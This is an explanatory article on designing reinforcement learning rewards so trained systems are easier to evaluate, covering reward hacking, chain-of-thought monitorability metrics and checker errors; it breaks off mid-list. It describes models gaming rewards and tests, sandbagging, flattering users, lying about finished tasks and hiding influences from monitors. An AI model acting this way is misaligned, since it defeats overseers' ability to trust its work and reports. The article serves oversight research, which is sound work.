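# Designing reinforcement learning objectives so that the resulting behaviour is easier to evaluate

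## How reinforcement learning separates training from evaluation

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward based on the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. Engineers use these methods to control robots and simulated vehicles, and have used them since 2019 to train large language models.

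In most projects, people write down a reward, train a system on it, and only then ask how good the system is. Evaluability is how accurately and easily an evaluator can establish what a trained system does and how well it does it. In these projects, it is an unplanned by-product of training. Designers can instead make it an aim of training, through the reward, extra terms in the training objective, or the choice of training procedure. This often reduces performance somewhat or takes more computing time.

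### Policy, reward, return and value

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action. One sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. Training starts from a more or less random policy, which makes the temperature swing wildly. Over many runs, training shifts the policy towards choices that have led to more reward.

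Suppose the room warms by 2 degrees per step with the heater on, cools by 2 with it off, and starts at 65°F. Over five steps the sensible policy takes it to 67, 69, 71, 69 and 71 degrees. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their sum, the return, is 4. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

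With $\gamma = 0.9$ the same run has a return of about 3.1.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. In the toy thermostat example, without discounting, the value of 65°F is 4 and the value of 69°F is 5. Both would be 0 under a policy that never turned the heater on. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that the environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from long sequences of observations. Anyone evaluating a policy faces the same difficulty, because evaluation in the field's narrow sense means estimating the policy's value, averaged over the states in which it will start. This can be done by hand for the toy thermostat, but it requires data for a real building, where weather and open windows also affect the temperature.

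### The same scheme in language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the policy, the prompt serves as the state, and the whole response counts as a single action. Lambert lists other differences from traditional reinforcement learning: training begins from a model that has already learned language from a large body of text; prompts come from a dataset, so a response usually doesn't affect the next prompt; and the entire response receives one reward, without discounting. Agents that call tools and run code over many turns bring back some of the multi-step structure of traditional reinforcement learning.

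The reward can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The reward model's score then serves as the reward.

A program can also compute the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the same scheme with a checking function in place of the reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. For code, the checker may run unit tests. The model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, but the reward depends only on the answer. The method does not cover many everyday requests, such as those for an essay outline or a meal plan, because they have no reference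 answer to match. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that open models trained this way on mathematics scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied user requests.

Both versions commonly include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lambert writes the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

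where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two spread probability over possible responses. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. A small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

The algorithm that turns rewards into updates is often group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it at the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question their model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm scored each against the rest of its group:

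$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes responses with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any one response can affect the update. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards are identical, so the question gives no training signal. Unlike older methods such as PPO, GRPO does not train a separate network to estimate values.

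Guo and colleagues trained the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for using a required output format. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was light ($\beta = 0.001$), and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

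### Training first, evaluating afterwards

These objectives do not refer to an evaluator. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the dominant practice as learning an arbitrary policy and considering evaluation only afterwards. They argue that this order is part of why evaluation is hard.

The obvious way to evaluate a policy is to run it and average the returns. This estimate is unbiased, but it is noisy when there are few runs, and in the cases that matter most each run may be slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that crashes on one drive in twenty has about a 36% chance of finishing twenty test drives without a crash.

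Engineers therefore try to reuse old data. Off-policy evaluation reweights logs collected under an earlier policy to estimate how a new policy would have done. The standard method, importance sampling, divides the probability that the new policy takes each logged action by the probability that the old policy took it, then weights each run by the product of these ratios over all its steps. On long tasks, this product can become very large or very small. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, a run of 100 steps gets a weight of nearly 14,000; if it is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs. Deshmukh and colleagues left the whole-run version of the method out of their comparison on control tasks of 1,000 steps for this reason. The method also needs logs that contain the actions the new policy would take, and the available logs may not include them.

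Simulators and test courses are cheaper, but they differ from deployment, which biases the results. People accept a short driving test as evidence about a human driver because human skill generalises fairly smoothly from the test route to other roads. Deshmukh and colleagues caution that a neural network's test behaviour may not generalise in this way.

Two driving policies can have the same average return even if one drives moderately well in all weather and the other drives superbly in sunshine but badly in fog. A test on a sunny afternoon predicts the first policy's performance well but badly overrates the second, yet an ordinary reward does not favour either policy during training. A better estimator may help with evaluating the second policy, but training that avoids producing such a policy would also help.

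With language models, evaluators may also be unable to follow the output. Guo and colleagues deliberately left the content of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained, and it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which improved readability but slightly reduced performance. Checking software-engineering work also took so long that they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks.

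### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

All this assumes that the return measures the right thing. A reward is misspecified when it favours behaviour the designer did not intend. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores highly on the reward without doing the intended task. But a misspecified reward does not always cause reward hacking, because the system may never find the loophole during training.

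The best-known example involves a far simpler system than today's. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

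Training had worked in the sense that it found a policy with a high return. DeepMind (2020) explained that points for targets are a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to guide learning towards a final goal, and that such rewards can change which policy is best. They don't change it when they are potential-based, meaning that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. Without discounting, a boat that returns to where it started then gains no shaping reward from the trip, whereas in CoastRunners the boat gained points on every lap. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, similarly warn that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

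OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing performance, and used the game score both to train the agent and to measure its racing skill. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, so someone had to watch the boat to evaluate its racing.

Learned reward models have loopholes as well. Guo and colleagues avoided these models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models exploit them in large training runs. For general chat, where they had no reliable program to use instead, they confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines hacking in relation to familiar behaviour. A proxy reward is pursued within some reference range of behaviour, and hacking occurs when pursuing it leads to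 worse results on the true objective outside that range. Laidlaw's remedy is to balance the proxy against staying close to the reference behaviour, which is also the idea behind the drift penalty in language-model training.

### Putting the evaluator into the objective

Roboticists tried writing an observer's needs into an objective before any of this work on language models. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) studied what a person infers from watching a robot arm. Motion is predictable if it matches what a person who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if a person who does not know the goal can quickly work it out. If two cups are side by side, the predictable reach goes straight to one of them, while the legible reach swings wide, away from the other cup, so that the choice is clear early. Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences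 by assuming that observers expect efficient motion, and their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, optimised robot trajectories for legibility while limiting how surprising the motion could become. Novice users found the robot's intent easier to read within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the intent. The study used motion planners, but a reinforcement learning objective that rewards being understood can also push behaviour so far that it becomes harder to understand.

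Such objectives are in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how, because an observer's needs mostly concern how the agent behaves. The argument for including them anyway is that a designer deciding whether to deploy a system wants more from it than a high return.

The meaning of "easier to evaluate" depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. If the evaluator wants to know how well a policy will perform once deployed, training can favour policies whose results in a test that is small or needs few resources predict their later returns, as the evaluation-aware method of Deshmukh and colleagues does. The evaluator doesn't need to understand the policy's individual actions, and a policy that performs badly can still be perfectly predictable.

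Evaluators of a written proof or a piece of code more often want to know whether that particular answer is right. Programs can check some answers, but others have to be legible, which here means that a person or a weaker model should be able to tell whether they are correct. Roboticists use the word in a different sense. Prover-verifier training encourages this kind of legibility by rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can judge.

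An evaluator may instead need to know how the model arrived at its answer or action, for instance whether it solved a programming task or found a way round the tests. For that, the chain of thought has to be informative. DeepSeek-R1's language reward made the reasoning easier to read, but fluent reasoning in one language can still omit the consideration that decided the answer. Monitorability metrics measure informativeness directly, by scoring how accurately a separate model, the monitor, can predict a stated property of the behaviour from the reasoning or actions it reads.

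## Choosing what should become easier to evaluate, and how to measure it

A designer who wants a system that is easier to evaluate has to decide which property should become easier to establish, and for whom. Training for one property, such as predictable returns, may not improve another, such as informative reasoning.

A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that reasons in French. A monitor that can't process French can't use the reasoning, however complete it is. Because a better monitor can raise the score, the designer has to hold the monitor fixed to attribute a gain to training. This includes its instructions, the amount of compute it uses and the material it reads.

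The monitor does not need a full record of the model's computation. In a later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that does long multiplication but leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its reasoning. The omission makes the reasoning less than fully faithful, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. They treat faithfulness as the wrong target because it requires more than monitoring needs and may be impossible to measure.

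### Predicted returns and written solutions

If the aim is to predict a policy's performance, the measure is the gap between its true and estimated value. Deshmukh and colleagues define evaluability as a low mean squared error under a stated evaluation scheme:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[(V_\pi(s)-\hat V(s))^2\big].$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the policy's true value from starting state $s$, $\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's estimate, and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Training uses the squared error, but the reported metric is the mean absolute error, which has the same units as the return.

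Mean absolute error and mean squared error can rank evaluators differently. Suppose one evaluator is off by 1 in each of four states, while another is exactly right in three and off by 4 in the last. Both have a mean absolute error of 1, but their mean squared errors are 1 and 4. Squared error suits a designer who worries most about rare, large errors. Both measures compare values state by state, so overrating a car by 5 in sunshine and underrating it by 5 in fog counts as two errors, even if the average is correct. Deshmukh and colleagues obtained the true values from many simulated runs of each policy.

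For written solutions, the natural measures are how often checkers judge solutions correctly and how long they take. Accuracy needs to be measured separately for right and wrong solutions, because if 90% of the solutions are right, a checker who approves everything is 90% accurate and catches no mistakes. Time matters because checkers can often gain accuracy by working more slowly. If a new style of solution raises accuracy from 70% to 80% but doubles the checking time, it is unclear whether checking has become easier. Setting the same time limit for every solution makes accuracy easier to compare across styles.

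### Scoring a monitor

Uneven base rates cause the same trouble when the evaluator is a monitor reading a chain of thought. The monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property, such as cheating, that it flags. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it leaves unflagged. A common summary score, F1, instead combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged runs that really have the property:

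$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}.$$

Guan and colleagues reject F1 because precision depends on how common the property is, and models differ in how often they misbehave. They use g-mean² = TPR × TNR instead. The two scores come apart in simple cases:

| Monitor | Share of runs with the property | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 90% | 0.95 | 0 |
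| TPR and TNR both 0.99 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| TPR and TNR both 0.99 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The monitor that flags everything has an excellent F1 even though it is useless. The last two rows could describe one model before and after training that made it cheat less. The monitor distinguishes cheating from honest work equally well in both rows, but F1 falls by a third, so a designer tracking F1 would wrongly conclude that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

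A monitor with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95 has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags runs at random can expect to score at most 0.25, which it gets by flagging half of them (0.5 × 0.5). If it flags a tenth of them, it scores 0.09. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two rates, and Guan and colleagues squared it to penalise failures more sharply. Their monitors often have a TNR close to 1, which makes the score close to the TPR.

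Monitors with the same score can differ in how much cheating they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Swapping the two rates, to a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, also gives 0.76. In 10,000 runs of which 100 involve cheating, the original monitor would catch 80 of the cheating runs and raise 495 false alarms, while the swapped one would catch 95 and raise 1,980. Whether 15 more catches are worth nearly 1,500 more false alarms depends on who has to investigate them, so designers should report both rates beside the product.

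### OpenAI's test suite

Computing either rate requires knowing which runs have the property. For a question such as "did the hint influence this answer?", nobody can look up the truth. Guan and colleagues built a suite that gets round this in several ways. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists 13 evaluations across 24 environments in the suite, grouped into intervention, process and outcome-property tests.

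Intervention tests check whether a monitor can tell what influenced a model's answer. Researchers run the same problem many times with and without a change to the prompt, and the monitor has to find evidence that the change affected the result. In one example, the change is an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor indicated answer D. In a more natural version, the model is asked for a diagnosis, and half of the runs leave out one section of the patient's file, such as the laboratory results. The researchers tell the monitor that the model received the extra material in every run, even though half of the runs lacked it, so that the monitor can't separate the two groups by its instructions alone.

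Process tests measure whether a monitor can identify how the model reached a correct answer. Experts choose problems with few possible solutions and list the theorems that each solution needs. In one problem, the model must calculate a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels in a laboratory. The experts found three routes: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of these routes, and the monitor should be able to find it in the reasoning. A model that invented a fourth route would be marked down unfairly. A wrong answer is weak evidence about the route, since the model may have chosen a valid one and made an arithmetic mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore set the TNR to 1 for these tests, so the score is just the TPR.

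Outcome-property tests check whether the model did something that can be verified from its actions or final output. One set gives a model programming tasks with limits on running time or code length that no honest solution should meet. If the unit tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor should detect this. This inference is wrong if the task turns out to be possible, so a model that found an unexpectedly short honest solution would be mislabelled as cheating.

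The outcome-property tests are the most useful for a designer worried about reward hacking, because they concern misbehaviour directly, while many of the others use harmless behaviour as a stand-in. Guan and colleagues keep these harmless tests because well-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to provide enough examples, but how well they predict failures in real use remains an open question. Results vary widely by behaviour. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a set of tests in which the model judges personal disputes and may flatter the user by agreeing. In the Flaky-tools environment, the model's tools fail and it may lie about having finished the job. Guan and colleagues found that some of these lies left no trace in the reasoning, probably because a model can tell a simple lie without working it out first.

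Each test can run under three conditions, in which the monitor sees only the chain of thought (CoT-only), only the tool calls, their results and the final answer (action-only), or everything (all-messages). CoT-only monitors did far better than action-only ones, and all-messages monitors generally did best. The action-only results also give an estimate of how much oversight would remain if future models stopped reasoning in readable text. Comparisons between models depend on the condition. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least monitorable from its reasoning but did relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions.

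All the monitors in these comparisons were OpenAI models. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured OpenAI's other models, whose reasoning could be phrased similarly to the monitor's.

### Scoring intervention tests

Intervention tests need an adjusted true positive rate. When a model is given a hint and gives the hinted answer, we cannot tell from a single run whether the hint caused the answer or the model would have given it anyway.

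The two groups of runs do set a minimum. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer with the hint present, and $p_0$ the share without it. Among runs with the hint that end in the hinted answer, the fraction that the hint must have caused is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses it to show that a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of a model's correct diagnoses on a hard medical task, although the model's reasoning almost never mentioned this.

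A monitor gets full marks if it flags at least this fraction, and proportionally less if it flags fewer:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{mc}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{R}\right).$$

The subscript stands for "minimal criterion", and TPR is the share of hinted answers, in runs with the hint, that the monitor attributes to the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 runs without it. Then $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $R = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, so the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 hinted answers. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, its TPR is 0.6 and TPR_mc is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

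The criterion is lenient. Guan and colleagues describe a model that guesses among four options when it has no hint. When it has a hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It gives the hinted answer in 85% of runs with the hint, so $R$ is about 0.71, but the hint caused 94% of those answers. A monitor could therefore miss nearly a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still score 1. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that TPR_mc is an upper bound on the monitor's detection rate for such answers.

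The full intervention score also covers false alarms:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{mc}} \times \sqrt{\mathrm{TNR}_{1} \times \mathrm{TNR}_{0}}.$$

$\mathrm{TNR}_0$ is the share of runs without the hint that the monitor does not flag. $\mathrm{TNR}_1$ is the same share among runs that had the hint but gave a different answer. If these are 1.00 and 0.81 in the worked example, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Guan and colleagues keep the two rates separate because pooling them could let easy successes on runs without the hint mask poor results on the harder runs with it. Bürger and colleagues leave out the negative rates. They argue that an intervention can influence a run without producing the target answer, so a flag on such a run is not reliably a false alarm.

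Scores are also unreliable when an intervention has only a weak effect. If a hint raises the hinted answer from 40% of runs to 42%, $R$ is below 0.05, and a monitor that flags one hinted answer in twenty scores 1. With only 30 runs in each group, chance can produce a much larger apparent effect. The original rule kept every problem with a positive measured effect, which misled OpenAI during one large training run. The score on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, appeared to fall late in training because the model had largely stopped sandbagging on these problems and the monitor was penalized for not finding a motive behind ordinary mistakes.

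Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 12. Using the same runs for both steps would favour problems whose effects were exaggerated by chance. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 of training onward, so OpenAI would no longer report a score for those steps. Other developers have begun to adopt the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses both g-mean² and the two-stage filter to compare its model with an open model of similar size.

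### Longer reasoning and smaller models

On this suite, models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Developers can use this after training, since many models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort. The effect of length also complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. When the model reasoned for longer, its score mostly recovered, though a few environments still showed a loss. A designer comparing two training methods should therefore plot monitorability against reasoning length. Otherwise, a method that only makes the model's reasoning longer will look like one that makes it clearer.

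Model size also affects how easy a model is to monitor, because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes and so can do more of its thinking without showing it in the text. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of effort. A small model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort on capability tests while being easier to monitor.

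OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the drawback of replacing a large model at low effort with a small model that uses more computation. The tax is either the extra computation needed to match the large model's capability at low effort, or the somewhat lower capability when both models use the same amount of computation. Suppose the large model solves 70% of problems at low effort, and the small model needs three times the computation to solve 70%. If the large model would solve 73% with three times the computation, the tax is either a tripling of computation or a loss of 3 percentage points of accuracy.

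Those figures are invented. OpenAI describes the trade it measured as slightly less capability for far more monitorability. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison ignored how long users would wait for an answer. The result is good evidence that this trade is possible, but a developer would need to measure its size again for other models and tasks. The trade may also become less favourable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, although the large reinforcement learning runs in the earlier study had not materially reduced monitorability.

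Monitoring can improve without any change to the model being monitored. Monitors did better when they reasoned for longer, and gained more from the extra reasoning when they could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answer. This helped most when the models had used low reasoning effort. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answer helped less, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. Developers can limit the extra computation by asking such questions only in suspicious cases.

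### Fixing an acceptable cost in advance

Making behaviour easier to evaluate usually makes something else worse, so the designer should decide how much loss is acceptable before seeing the results. Otherwise the designer can easily pick, from many trained models, the one whose mix of gain and loss looks best, and call the loss acceptable afterwards. The decision needs a baseline trained on the task reward alone, a minimum gain and a maximum loss. For example, a team might accept a drop in accuracy of at most 2 percentage points and at most twice the computation per answer if g-mean² rises by at least 0.10 at the same TNR. A minimum final score is also sensible where people will rely on the monitor, because even a large gain, from 0.30 to 0.50, may leave it too weak to use.

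The same budget should include the resources the evaluator uses. For written solutions, these are mainly the checkers' hours. For a monitor, the *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds the price of the text it reads to the price of the text it writes. The total depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads. If an agent's run has 100 messages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), a monitor that reads every message once processes 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole history after each message processes about 2.5 million.

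A smaller monitor costs less per token, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the property it monitors. The benchmark measures accuracy with AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one. On one dataset, monitors that read step by step kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On another, built around injection attacks, the better step-by-step version fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion one. A team monitoring several properties therefore needs to set a budget for each.

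## Writing a reward that a program or a reader can check

Once the designer has set a target, a measure and a budget, they can write the reward. An evaluator can't tell from a score of 0.7 alone what the system did to earn it, but some ways of writing the objective also let a program or a person check which requirements a single run met.

| Objective | What an evaluator can check | What it leaves out |
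|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals a reference | The reasoning behind the answer |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output on chosen inputs | All other inputs |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement captures the intended problem |
| Pass-fail tests on a run | Which requirements the run met | Behaviour that no test measures |
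| Reward machine | Which stage of a task the run reached | Behaviour between the listed events |
| Rubric | Which listed criteria a grader considers met | Faults nobody listed, and the grader's mistakes |
| Process reward | Which steps a grader considers sound | Flaws that sound-looking steps can hide |

### Answers, unit tests and proofs

Answer matching is the simplest verifiable reward. A program extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Anyone can rerun the comparison. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Training on correctness alone can also make written solutions harder to follow.

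Comparing an answer with the reference can go wrong, because 1/2 and 0.5 are equal but do not match as text. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, the share of correct answers they accept falls to between 35% and 58%. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

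Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because no finite set of tests covers every input. When researchers expanded the tests in the standard coding benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an attacker with repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Having a language model write extra tests can introduce the opposite error. Of the tests for software repairs written this way, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch.

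A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step is valid, so an evaluator doesn't need to read the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement, because Lean checks only that the proof proves the statement as written. If whoever formalised a theorem gave it contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so a valid proof is no evidence that the intended theorem is true. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them mechanically proven, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. Reading a short statement is still far less work than reading a long proof, so this reward makes evaluation easier.

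### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker rewards all 200 correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 200 of the 240 rewarded answers, or 83%, are correct.

If training made every rewarded response more likely by the same factor, that share would stay at 83% and accuracy would rise with the reward. But the 40 wrong answers may have something in common, such as a phrase that fools the checker. A trick that works on every question is often easier to learn than solving each question. The figures could then develop like this:

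| Per 1,000 responses | Start | Later | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Wrong but accepted | 40 | 120 | 900 |
| Average reward | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are correct | 83% | 60% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 5% | 15% | 92% |

The reward rises throughout while accuracy falls. The checker has not changed, but its 5% error rate applied only to the untrained model's responses.

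Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer, training reduces accuracy while reward rises whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the checker accepts more responses overall. Two things affect $q$. First, wrong answers that are already common among the accepted ones contribute more to each update, which tends to make them more common still. Second, the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones may be even more typical of the trick than of correct answers. This second effect can also work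 in the opposite direction and protect correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tested the analysis on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking easy, since the researchers planted the hint and 30% of the demonstrations used to prepare the model were hacks. But models also find shortcuts that nobody planted. On puzzles that require inferring a general rule from labelled examples, models have learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, because the checker tests only the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

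Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot be used to tell whether wrong answers were accepted, because the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. Information about correctness has to come from outside the record. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them.

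Random errors do much less damage, because a model cannot learn to trigger them. In theory they shrink the learning signal by the factor

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

If random errors reverse 40% of all verdicts, $J$ is 0.2 and learning should be slow but still in the right direction. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the optimistic side of this debate, but acknowledges that the errors of language-model graders are neither uniform nor independent.

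*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding faults to an exact arithmetic checker. Random errors and most systematic rejections of correct answers only delayed learning. When the checker systematically accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger word, the effect depended on the behaviour that came with the word. When any response containing "Certainly" earned the reward, the model put the word before otherwise ordinary reasoning, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote Python-like code, made up the code's output and ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

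The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer led to a plateau. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, apparently because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using the exact checker on one training step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. A designer should therefore measure a checker's errors on the model's own responses, at both the beginning and the end of training.

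### Test-driven reinforcement learning

Control tasks often have several requirements at once and no reference answer to match. In Walker-Run, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot should run upright, the standard reward is

$$\frac{3\,\text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5\,\text{move} + 1}{6},$$

where each term lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 0.5 could come from a robot with perfect posture that scores 0.4 for speed. It could also come from a robot at full speed that is perfectly upright but scores only a third for standing height. An evaluator who sees the reward cannot tell which.

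*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) replaces the reward formula with tests on a whole run. Pass-fail tests define the goal. For Walker-Run, they require the cosine of the torso's angle to be at least 0.9, its height at least 1.2 and its speed at least 8. Indicative tests return a number for each metric and guide learning while the robot still fails the pass-fail tests. The designer sets thresholds and doesn't have to choose weights.

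The algorithm learns by comparing pairs of runs in a fixed order:

1. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the algorithm goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and the first test that only one run passes decides.
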